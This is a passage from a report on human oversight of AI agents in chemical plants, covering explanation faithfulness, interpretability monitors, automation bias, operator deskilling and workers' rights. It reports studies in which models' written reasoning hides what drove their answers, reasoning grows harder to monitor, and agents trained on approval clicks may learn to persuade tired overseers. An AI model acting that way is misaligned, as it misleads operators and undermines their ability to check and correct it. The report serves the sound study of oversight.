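A language model can also explain its answer in words. Operators will find this the easiest kind of explanation to read, but it has the weakest connection to what produced the answer. Engineers calculate an attribution or a counterfactual from how the model responds to different inputs, whereas a written explanation is more text from the same model and may be wrong about why the model gave that answer.

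### Whether stated reasons match the real ones

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several tests. A researcher can remove the reasoning or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer doesn't change, the reasoning was probably unnecessary. If the reasoning is faithful, rewording it should not change the answer, but inserting an error should.

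The largest recent set of measurements comes from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which tested 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints that pointed to a particular answer. Where a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Young summarises, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

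The day shift's note about the condenser is much like one of these hints. In Young's tests, the reasoning acknowledged sycophantic hints, which appeal to a model's tendency to agree with its user, 53.9% of the time. An agent could therefore take its diagnosis from the log and cite only the valve and the pressure to justify it.

What operators can judge also depends on which part of the output they read. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. An operator who sees only a two-sentence summary is reading the less informative part, so the plant should at least keep the full reasoning for engineers and investigators. Longer reasoning isn't necessarily more honest, however, as Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer.

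These percentages are inexact because they depend partly on the scoring method. When Young applied three automatic scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The gap between his best and worst models is far larger than that, but a plant should not choose one model over another just because it scores five points higher. Answering exam questions is also very different from running a distillation column.

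Training can make the problem worse. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which rewarding models only for correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. A vendor that rewards an agent only when the plant recovers would be training it the same way.

A firm with a simulator can test whether its agent's stated reasons are the ones behind its proposals. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which researchers change the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the agent's stated reason for cutting the feed is that the valve is almost fully open, engineers can run the case again with the valve at 60%. If the agent still proposes the cut and still attributes the problem to the condenser, the valve position was not the reason for its proposal.

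### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes between input and output, to try to avoid relying on the model's own account. For years, the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, aimed to understand these computations completely. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved towards work that can help safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

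One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may be becoming less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Young tested older and mostly smaller models, so the newest models may do worse than his figures indicate.

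Tools that translate an AI model's internal activity into text are improving, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them in its own operations. Yet Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A preliminary report in *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. Its tool averages over many positions in texts to read out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation, but some positions add so much noise that they corrupt the average. An improved version that mostly discards the bad data finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably.

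Such tools require access to the model's internals, so a plant must either run an open-weight model or rely on the vendor to do the monitoring. Even a perfect readout would show only that the model had represented a fouled condenser, and the operator would still have to check whether the condenser was fouled.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

The best industrial evidence that explanations can help comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. For *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers there to inspect 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, within 35 minutes. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map that coloured the places where the AI suspected a defect. The results cover 48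 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience. A second experiment used the same design with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

| | Person with score | Person with score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Circuit boards** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
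| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| **Chest X-rays** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | |

The heat maps raised the factory workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faultless and defective items. The workers took about five seconds per picture with or without the heat maps.

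In a batch of 200 boards, the AI alone made about five mistakes, passing two defective boards and rejecting three good ones. Workers who saw only the AI's score made about 13, mostly by overruling the AI when it was right. Workers with heat maps made about three. They passed roughly two defective boards, the same as the AI alone, but rejected fewer good ones. For a factory concerned mainly with defects reaching customers, workers with heat maps therefore did no better on average than the AI alone.

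The figures for wrong AI outputs are also based on very few cases. Each worker saw only five, so the difference between overruling 86.4% and 96.9% of them is about half a board per worker.

With the X-rays, heat maps made the radiologists more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. The results probably differ because a factory worker can compare a coloured patch with the picture of a faultless board and see, for example, that a component is missing. A radiologist has no such reference, and a coloured shadow may look more suspicious simply because it is coloured. If this is right, an explanation helps people catch errors when it directs them to something they can check. The agent's remark about a note in the log helps only if the operator can find the note and look at the condenser.

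Senoner and colleagues left two workers who approved every board out of the main analysis. The overall findings held with them included, but in a real factory these are the people whose oversight most needs attention. The experiment also can't show how well the workers would have done without AI, because every group used it.

### A simulated formaldehyde plant

Operators in a control room have a harder task than people judging a row of pictures, because the plant keeps changing while they think. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a European team's test of decision support on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and has 80 alarms. The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff familiar with the process, in four groups of 23. The first group had paper procedures and unsorted alarms, and each later group had more support than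 the one before, up to an AI.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared a group that had AI support with a group that had only on-screen procedures. In the AI system, a probabilistic model looked for the fault and picked out the relevant steps of the procedure. A learned controller then proposed an exact setting, which appeared on the screen only if it fell within the range the probabilistic model recommended.

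Participants with the AI reacted sooner, recovered faster and had fewer alarms. In the simplest scenario, where a pressure controller failed, they reacted in 107 seconds on average, compared with 276 seconds for those without it. In the hardest scenario, with a flood of alarms, the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups did about equally well at bringing the plant back to a safe state.

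Abbas and colleagues also report better overall performance without the AI, which is hard to interpret because they define the score by recovery time, and recovery was faster with the AI. More important for human control, situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what the plant is doing and will do next, was lower in the group with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that this group looked more at the suggestion box and less at the procedures, which may explain the difference. They solved the problem sooner but understood it less well, so they would have been less prepared if the suggestion had been wrong.

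But none of the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. The researchers treated its proposed settings as ideal and counted departures from them as errors, so the experiment measured how well people follow good advice. It did not test whether they would notice a bad suggestion.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures, and that some turned to the AI only when they had no time to follow a procedure properly. This is understandable, but it means they relied on the AI when they had the least time to check it. When the AI and the procedures seemed to conflict, participants tended to abandon the AI. These conflicts were partly an unintended result of the design, because the AI showed a shortened version of the same procedure.

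### Why rare errors get through

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself. Complacency is the related habit of watching a machine less closely because it has been reliable. Even a diligent operator may accept a bad proposal, or miss a problem because the agent did not flag it.

Suppose the agent is wrong once in 200 proposals and a proper check takes three minutes. The operator then has to spend ten hours checking for each error she might find. If she receives ten proposals a shift, she will see a bad one about once in 20 shifts, and nearly all her checks will confirm that the agent was right. She might reasonably respond by checking less, but that makes her more likely to miss a bad proposal.

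When bad proposals are rare, a larger share of the operator's objections are also mistaken. The table shows what happens to 1,000 proposals if her checks catch 90% of the bad ones but also lead her to reject 5% of the good ones. It covers two error rates for the AI system, one of which matches the share of defective boards in the Siemens experiment.

| | 14% of proposals bad | 0.5% of proposals bad |
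|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 140 | 5 |
| Bad proposals she rejects | 126 | 4.5 |
| Good proposals she rejects | 43 | 50 |
| Share of her rejections that are right | 75% | 8% |

Her skill is the same in both columns, but with the more reliable agent about 11 of every 12 objections are mistaken. She will reasonably start to doubt herself, and a manager who sees a list of needless overrides may ask her to trust the system more. She will then find it harder to object when she is right.

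Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that defects were more common in their experiment than in normal work, but argue that this hardly affects the comparison because both groups saw the same pictures. That argument is fair for comparing heat maps with scores alone. The results are a less reliable guide to how many errors workers would catch on a line where almost every board is good.

The agent's rare errors are likely to occur in unusual conditions, such as a start-up after a long shutdown. The operator also has less experience of those conditions, so both may be least reliable at the same time.

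### Whether the combination beats the AI alone

Gaube and colleagues describe three ways oversight can be effective, each more demanding than the last. People can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or achieve synergy, in which person and AI together do better than either alone. Firms that put a person in the loop often assume they will get synergy.

Research from other fields gives little support for that assumption. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, particularly on decision tasks. The Siemens workers who had only a score were seven points less accurate than the AI, which fits this pattern, but those with heat maps were slightly more accurate than it. The formaldehyde experiment cannot show whether the pattern holds in control rooms, because the AI never managed the plant by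 itself.

An average also hides the rare, serious errors that matter most in a plant. An operator who slightly lowers the quality of a thousand routine decisions but prevents one explosion is well worth having. A firm should therefore ask which errors the operator is there to catch and whether she could recognise them. She may add little to a software check of small feed changes, but she is likely to add much more when she has her own evidence about a diagnosis that would shut a unit down.

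### Changing how the operator checks

One remedy is for the operator to make her own diagnosis before she sees the agent's. Suppose the agent is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, and she would be wrong in 10 on her own. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in 0.5 cases on average, so 4.5 of the agent's 5 errors will show up as disagreements. If she instead sees the agent's answer first and adopts four out of five of its wrong diagnoses, only one error will show up.

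This practice takes time and leads to more disagreements. In another 9.5 cases she will be wrong and the agent right, so the two will disagree about 14 times in 100, and somebody has to settle each one. An operator with a trip 25 minutes away may not have time for that. A plant could keep the practice for decisions with serious consequences and for a random sample of routine ones. The sample would also show how often the two disagree when neither has influenced the other.

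Showing the AI's uncertainty can help the operator decide where to spend her time. In the grading workshops, Faas and colleagues gave overseers 20 minutes for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants felt better about focusing on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses than about checking everything. A confidence figure supports such selective checking if it is calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the diagnoses marked 60% are right. The firm can test the calibration using its records.

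A confidence figure misleads operators when it is high and the model is wrong. If the figure comes from comparing several networks, as in Luo and colleagues' cooling controller, networks trained on the same poor records may agree closely and all be mistaken. A language model's statement that it is 90% sure is also generated text, and the firm should give it no weight until it has checked such statements against outcomes.

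Independent measurements avoid this problem. On the column, the pressure controller opens the cooling-water valve when the condenser is fouled, but also when the cooling water is warm. A thermometer on the water supply, wired separately from the agent, helps distinguish these causes. If the water is 5 K warmer than usual, the agent's diagnosis of fouling is doubtful. If its temperature is normal, fouling is more likely, though gas trapped in the condenser could also raise the pressure. Operators can check the reading in seconds, and it doesn't depend on what the day shift wrote. Independent measurement is the remedy most worth paying for, and it is useful even without an explanation of the model.

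Many approval screens require a reason only when the operator disagrees, which makes agreeing easier, especially on a night shift. Requiring a reason for either choice removes that difference, but operators can simply type "agree" or copy the agent's own sentence. It would be better to require operators to enter one reading they have looked up themselves, though this would be practical for four proposals an hour but not forty. A click alone is weak evidence that an operator has assessed a proposal. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants had to press a button to acknowledge each AI suggestion, and Amazu and colleagues found that they often overlooked it.

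Ordinary screen design deserves as much care as the explanations. One participant in the same experiment meant to close a window but pressed the emergency shutdown button instead, because both buttons were blue.

### Whether a validated system needs explaining

Some engineers would object that much of the effort to explain an AI system's decisions is misplaced. People rely on many things because they have a good record, without understanding how they work. If a controller has passed its tests and run well for years, explaining each move adds work and may lead operators to overrule it when it is right.

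For a narrow controller that makes many similar decisions, the objection is strong. A rule from statistics helps to show how strong. If *n* independent decisions have all been good, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

3 / *n*

The controller at Yokkaichi made roughly a hundred decisions a day, or about 146,000 in four years. If the decisions were independent and all good, its error rate would be below about 1 in 49,000. The real assurance is weaker because each decision follows closely on the last. But the record covers four winters and four summers, and it gives more confidence than any explanation of a single valve movement could.

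The same calculation makes it hard to establish the reliability of an agent that handles rare events. If the condenser fouls twice a year, five years of perfect diagnoses provide only ten cases, which is still compatible with an error rate of one in four. A simulator can supply thousands more cases, but only of faults that somebody thought to simulate. A vendor's update also makes the old record a weaker basis for trusting the agent, and drift can do the same without an update.

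Even validated systems sometimes fail. TAIMI's *Steps Towards Meta-Theoretical Foundations for Resilient Human-AI Transformation in Industrial Systems* uses an example from glass tempering to argue that AI should leave operators able to diagnose problems when the automation fails. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but the lower situation awareness in the formaldehyde experiment makes the concern plausible.

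How much a system must explain also depends on who is relying on it. At Yokkaichi, the night operator may need only a good record, a few independent readings and a switch she knows she is allowed to use. The engineer who approves the next version of the model needs to know what changed and which old tests still apply.

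## Human-centred work, operator skill and workers' say

A switch that disconnects the AI is useful only if the operator can then run the column herself. She needs practice, enough time and enough standing in the firm to use the switch, all of which depend on her employer. European policy-makers discuss such questions under the name Industry 5.0.

### What Industry 5.0 asks for

The name "Industry 5.0" responds to Industry 4.0, a German label from 2011 for factories built around connected sensors, data and AI. The European Commission's policy brief *Industry 5.0* (2021) argues that Industry 4.0 came to focus on efficiency and neglected its original aims of social fairness and sustainability. The brief calls for industry to be human-centric, sustainable and resilient (able to keep producing through a crisis).

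In a workplace, "human-centric" means the technology adapts to the worker. Employers should treat workers as an investment and involve them closely in designing and introducing robots and AI. Workers should be able to get an explanation of an algorithm's decision and object to the decision if it undermines their dignity. Everyone should also understand roughly how AI works, which the brief calls a first requirement for people to stay in control of it.

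None of this is binding on firms. The brief describes itself as a concept paper and acknowledges that companies that invest early may temporarily lose some competitiveness. The European Commission's *Industry 5.0* web page now lists a network of more than 350 members and a prototype self-assessment tool for organisations, presented in March 2026.

*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey, cites reviews which found that studies in the field neglect workers' autonomy, trust and stress, and that researchers have rarely tested their frameworks in practice. Some technology described as human-centric may also be unwelcome to workers. The survey describes a Commission roadmap that includes technology for tracking mental and physical strain. If a wristband detects that an operator is tired, she could get a break or a bad appraisal, depending on who sees the data.

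### Where the savings come from

Industry 5.0's human-centred ideal gives AI the repetitive and hazardous work and leaves judgement to people. In *Generative AI as a Geopolitical Factor in Industry 5.0*, Wasi, Eram and colleagues (2025) argue that generative AI increasingly conflicts with this ideal, because AI agents can now make decisions and carry out tasks with little supervision, often in ways that nobody can inspect. The paper is mostly about national power and supply chains, and it does not measure the conflict in any plant.

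Part of the conflict comes from the models' opacity, which independent instruments and good testing can reduce. Another part is financial and would remain even if every model were transparent. A firm saves money with an agent largely by removing human steps, such as reading the log, diagnosing the problem and changing a set point, but the people who oversee the agent stay competent by doing those steps.

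Suppose a plant has five crews of three control-room operators, and an agent allows it to run each crew with two, saving five jobs out of fifteen. If the ten remaining operators each spend a tenth of their hours running the process by hand or on a simulator, that practice takes up the equivalent of one job, so the plant still saves four. The third operator is much harder to replace during an upset, when someone has to go and look at the condenser while the others watch the rest of the plant.

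*Process industry disrupted* (Vegter, Blok and Wesselink, 2025) describes a chemical plant where a manager said that nobody was losing a job, but that he no longer needed to hire as many people. Shifts would get smaller and each operator would take on more. He mentioned a fear of being solely responsible for the plant with only three workers.

### The case for removing human steps

Removing a human step can benefit the worker who did it. The Commission's brief reports 3.3 million non-fatal workplace accidents and more than 3,500 deaths in the EU in 2017. According to the brief, dangerous and strenuous tasks would be relatively easy to automate in the three sectors with the most accidents. The need to keep operators in practice at skills such as diagnosing a fouled condenser is no reason to keep exposing them to solvent fumes.

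Workers' roles can also expand. In Factory2Fit, an EU-funded project, workers tested and developed ideas in a virtual model of their factory, and the brief reports early signs of better productivity and well-being. *Editorial for the Research topic* (Mentzas, Hribernik and colleagues, 2024) introduces a collection of papers on AI that extends workers' abilities. One paper describes a language-model tool that answers factory operators' questions and helps them analyse problems. Another, on Chinese manufacturing from 2011 to 2020, found that AI replaced jobs in the short term and created them in the longer term, and that low-skilled workers were the most exposed.

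A senior operator at a pharmaceutical plant told Vegter and colleagues that new technology had made the work lighter, because operators no longer had to count cells themselves. It had also brought new tasks, because someone has to install the acidity probe in the reactor, verify it and check that it is measuring correctly. Those tasks keep operators close to the equipment, which they need to be to judge an AI agent's diagnosis. Whether a job grows or shrinks probably depends less on the AI than on what the firm does with the hours it saves.

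### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of how automation affects the remaining operators came from process control. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to its operator's problems. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, along with the job of watching the automatic system and taking over when it cannot handle a situation.

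An operator who mostly monitors an automated process is badly prepared to take over from it. Manual skill fades without use, and an operator who is out of practice may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Knowledge fades too, because people learn which responses work by trying them and seeing the result. Watching a screen does not replace this practice, since hardly anyone can stay alert for long when almost nothing happens on it. The first operators of an automated plant still bring skills from manual control, but their successors will never have learned them.

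Suppose the column has 24 pressure upsets a year, shared among five crews, so each crew deals with about five. If an agent resolves nine in ten, each crew will deal with one roughly every two years. Those upsets will also be harder than average, because the agent could not resolve them.

Bainbridge argued that, paradoxically, the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because they give operators the least practice.

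An operator who is out of practice does less harm if the fallback is a conventional controller or a planned shutdown, because nobody has to take over. But she would still have to deal with any fault that only a person can remedy, for example by starting a spare pump.

### Measured skill loss

The best field data on whether Bainbridge's argument holds for AI come from medicine. In colonoscopy, software can mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on how clinicians perform without AI after getting used to it.

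Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. Losing a fifth of the detection rate would be serious, but the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

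A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
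|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software. The part of this gain that seemed to last disappears once the analysis allows for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did very few procedures in the last phase. Neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning.

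That is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish result. Within the margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23% or risen to about 31%, so a loss of five points would still fit the data. The Polish doctors also worked without AI in only some procedures while their centres used it routinely, whereas the Norwegian doctors had to work without it every time once it was gone. Regular unaided work may protect the skill.

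Neither study's findings apply directly to a control room. A doctor using polyp software still steers the instrument and looks at every image, while an operator whose column runs itself gives up far more of the task and could therefore lose more skill. However, plants already rehearse emergencies, whereas hospitals cannot stage a real polyp. To measure any loss, a plant can time its operators on a fixed set of simulated faults before it installs an agent, then repeat the test every six months with the agent switched off.

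### Who rewrites the operator's job

Skill also depends on which tasks remain in the job, and operators often have little say in that. Vegter and colleagues studied a chemical plant where researchers were developing a data-analysis tool and a pharmaceutical plant that had recently installed one. They warn that such tools may let engineers "re-script" operators' work.

At the chemical plant, the researcher who had built the tool wanted people in different roles to discuss it. Managers and a senior technologist came to the online meeting, but nobody had invited the operators. The reason given was that operators had little access to video calls. Those at the meeting decided that technologists should keep the tool for now.

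The plant manager had a respectable reason for this. Operators rehearse scenarios until everyone knows their part, and he thought their caution, including their dislike of technology whose workings they cannot see, was healthy. That is a good reason to keep an unfinished tool out of the control room, but not to exclude operators from the meeting that decides what the tool is for.

Some engineers at the plant had a lower opinion of operators. One thought that only four or five of the 30 really understood the process and that the others merely reasoned from experience. One engineer thought operators at the panel should leave the settings alone unless something stops or looks abnormal. Bainbridge's argument applies to that plan, because operators would have to act when something looks abnormal after months of not touching the settings.

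An engineer had also wanted to automate a list of about twenty checks that the panel operator usually wrote out. The idea went no further because people were attached to the list, which he found funny. But writing out the readings makes the operator look at each one, whereas a printed list can be filed unread.

At the pharmaceutical plant, a useful tool did not fit the operators' work. It once alerted the senior operator by email that acidity in a reactor was drifting, before the ordinary monitoring showed a problem, and he corrected it quickly. But he had no spare screen for the tool and could not watch it for eight hours. His colleagues stopped logging in, leaving him as the only one who still did. The head of data analytics saw a related fault in the models, which flagged that a process needed attention but could not show the reason. She wanted operators to be able to disagree with a model.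 A process specialist there said that the company now first asks operators which problems they find hard to identify, and only then offers a model.

Vegter and colleagues conclude that operators should take part in developing AI, give feedback while the firm introduces it, and be able to adapt it. Their evidence comes from about a dozen interviews and some remote visits at two plants in 2020 and 2021. Four of the six companies they had recruited withdrew, mostly because managers saw little benefit in the research. The study makes the problem believable but cannot show how common it is, and it predates language-model agents.

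In the glass-tempering case that TAIMI describes, researchers Bastian Tammentie and Vivek Kant argue that operators' agency and trust depend on how transparent the AI is and how the designers divide tasks between it and the operator. An AI that sets a furnace and displays only the settings could leave the operator idle until the glass starts breaking. If it also displayed the readings and left some settings to the operator, the operator would have a reason to keep thinking about the furnace. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, similarly warns that total reliance on data and algorithmic control makes production more precise but can diminish what human skill contributes.

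### Designing around the people who do the work

In *Human-centered AI for industry 5.0 (HUMAI5.0)*, Passalacqua, Cabour and colleagues (2024) offer firms a design method for human-centred AI, partly because the field has paid so little attention to human factors. Of 4,885 studies found in a search on Industry 4.0 and human factors, only 36 were mainly about human factors.

The method has six steps. Designers analyse the work and the people who do it, then identify which tasks the AI would add or remove. They assess what the new tasks would demand, including whether workers would still feel competent and in control of their decisions. They measure those demands and the results, design the work accordingly, and measure again once the system is running. Firms are most likely to skip the last step, since by then they have paid for the system.

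The first use case concerned the last worker on a snowshoe assembly line, who checks for defects. Passalacqua and colleagues compared manual inspection with two versions of an AI system. In version A the AI was always right and decided which snowshoes went to customers. In version B it was right 83% of the time and the worker decided. Nine engineering students, each assigned to one of the three conditions, sorted 30 snowshoes, six of them defective.

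Inspection was faster and more accurate with either version than by hand, and the study found no difference between the two. Students with version B felt more autonomous and more motivated, and Passalacqua and colleagues recommend it, but nine people is a small sample for these conclusions. The versions differed in reliability and authority, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. An AI that makes about five mistakes in 30 gives a person plenty to do. If it made one mistake in 500, the worker would still have the final say but might be as bored as with version A.

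The second use case is closer to real work. A project team was developing a machine-vision system to help inspectors examine used aircraft engine parts, such as discs and blades. Earlier attempts had failed because the automated diagnoses did not match the inspectors'. The team therefore studied how inspectors reach a judgement and based the system's requirements on that. The chapter only outlines the case and gives no results, but the team was right to study the inspectors first, because engineers cannot build a system that responds to inspectors' reasons without knowing what those reasons are.

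Employers can also learn from workers' overrides. In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells packers which box to use for an order. In a 2022 study, Jiankun Sun, Dennis Zhang and colleagues found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes the packer knew something the algorithm did not, and sometimes the prescribed packing was too awkward to carry out. The researchers trained a model to predict when packers would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those orders in advance. In a randomised field experiment, packers switched boxes for 23.8% of the targeted packages, compared with 29.5% under the original instructions, and packed them 4.5% faster.

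This is a good example of changing a system so that it tracks workers' reasons. It took only a record of what packers did and someone who took that record seriously, with no special interface. But the model learned when packers would switch boxes, not necessarily why. This hardly matters with boxes, because an oversized box only wastes some cardboard. If a plant trained an agent to predict its operators' overrides, the agent would learn their mistakes along with their knowledge. To tell the two apart, the plant would have to ask operators for their reasons and check them against what happened.

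### Permission to stop

Operators must also know that they are allowed to override the system and believe that they will not suffer for doing so. The operators at Yokkaichi did not know that they were allowed to.

Suppose that withdrawing the agent and slowing the column costs €20,000 in lost production, and that if the agent is badly wrong, carrying on will cost €1 million. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious error is above

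20,000 / 1,000,000 = 2%

At that threshold, every stop is a good decision, even though 49 of every 50 will turn out to have been unnecessary. A manager who judges each stop by its outcome will reprimand the operator for those 49, and she will soon stop pressing the button even though nobody told her not to. A firm should therefore judge a stop by what the operator knew when she made it.

Pay, like a reprimand, can discourage an operator from stopping the agent. If the crew's bonus depends on tonnes produced, each unnecessary stop costs her and her colleagues money. She may be skilled and well informed but lack what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, because her pay rewards output. It would help to stop tying the bonus of whoever oversees the agent to output. It would also help to let any operator take the agent out of service without asking, but require a second person's agreement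 to turn it back on.

It also helps to make stopping routine. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord that calls a team leader. The line stops only if they cannot solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed position. Workers do this often, so it does not look like an accusation or a panic. A control room's separate command for withdrawing the AI can work similarly if operators use it often enough for it to seem ordinary. European law protects workers who leave their post in serious and imminent danger, but an operator who merely doubts a diagnosis is seldom in such danger, so she depends on the firm's own rules for protection.

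### Agents and the people who approve them

Even an operator with all these protections may get worse at overseeing AI agents as she does it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who mostly approves an agent's steps gets less practice at the task and loses track of what is going on. Repeated requests for approval wear down her attention. Automation bias adds to the problem. Experienced programmers, for example, treat a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

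The most original part of the paper describes a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approvals. Tired overseers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, so training may favour agents that produce them, which makes careful checking less likely. If the column's vendor collects every "accept" click and trains the next model on them, the model could become better at persuading night operators but not at diagnosing condenser problems. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to check approvals against independent measures of how good the oversight was. A plant could require such checks in its contract, or forbid the vendor to train on the clicks.

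The position paper draws its evidence from programming, essay writing, medicine and older research on automation. None of this evidence covers operators who supervise agents in a plant. The Norwegian trial also shows that people can use AI without a measurable loss of skill. The claim that current designs can weaken oversight is well supported. The stronger claim, that overseeing an agent will generally erode the overseer's skill, remains a plausible prediction for plants. Precautions are still warranted because a firm would notice the loss only when it needed the skill.

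Mitchell and colleagues reject the argument that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a plan is under way. They also argue that better explanations will not solve the problem, because understanding them requires attention that is already declining, and that interface design cannot make up for a shift that is too long.

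Their remedies fall into six groups, which translate to a plant roughly as follows.

| Group | What a plant could do |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Ask for the operator's own diagnosis before showing the agent's |
| Decision design | Reserve her approval for decisions that need judgement |
| Behavioural monitoring | Track whether she approves faster as the shift goes on |
| Training and exercises | Have her run the column regularly without the agent |
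| Workload and scheduling | Enforce breaks and rotate people between tasks |
| Role design | Choose overseers who know the process and do not gain from approving |

They differ considerably in how well they suit a control room. Friction slows operators down during an upset, and they can also start responding to it out of habit. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, use Bainbridge's term "irony" for any solution that increases the problem it was meant to reduce, and apply it to training, procedures and design as well as automation. A pop-up with the question "what evidence would change your mind?" might make an operator think the first time, but by the fortieth time the operator would just click it away.

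Regular hours without the agent look like the best of these measures. They preserve the operator's skill, show whether the fallback still works and make withdrawing the agent routine. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotations and separate roles also keep working when the overseer's judgement declines, because they do not depend on that judgement at the time. But these measures take up staff hours, and a firm that bought the agent to save those hours will be tempted to start with the pop-up.

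Monitoring approval times and override rates could reveal that a crew is exhausted, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to appraise individuals. Operators who know that the firm is timing them can also wait thirty seconds before clicking, which would make the data look better without improving oversight.

### What workers' representatives can negotiate

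An individual operator can hardly bargain over such things, but a union or works council can. Works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a firm, have particularly strong rights in Germany. German employers must inform the council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes and discuss the effects on employees. The council can call in an expert to assess the AI. It also has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so the employer needs its agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board. This right would very probably cover a screen that records how quickly each operator approves proposals.

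That gives a council something to bargain with. It could accept the logging of approvals if managers see figures only for whole crews and never use them in appraisals. It could accept smaller crews in return for a minimum number of people during start-ups and a fixed share of paid hours for running the plant by hand. It could also secure a written rule that nobody will be disciplined for withdrawing the agent in good faith, which would protect operators from some of the blame that tends to fall on whoever is nearest when something goes wrong.

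Workers' representatives have their own interests. A union may defend a third operator's job mainly because she is a member, whether or not she improves anyone's control of the plant. The firm can reasonably ask what the third operator would do in an upset, and the union can ask the firm to show on a simulator that two are enough. The two sides can test the answers together.

A works council has less influence over an AI system once the firm has chosen a vendor and signed the contract. It can still negotiate over staffing, training and data, but it may be too late to change what the AI agent shows the operator or to give her an extra pressure gauge.

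## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

A works council can stop a firm from disciplining an operator who withdraws the agent, but it can do less for her if she leaves the agent running and vapour from the column burns a colleague. People will then ask who was at fault, who can explain what happened, who must pay and who should have prevented it, and these may be different people.

### The responsibility gap

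In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that blame requires knowledge and control. A machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do, and nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

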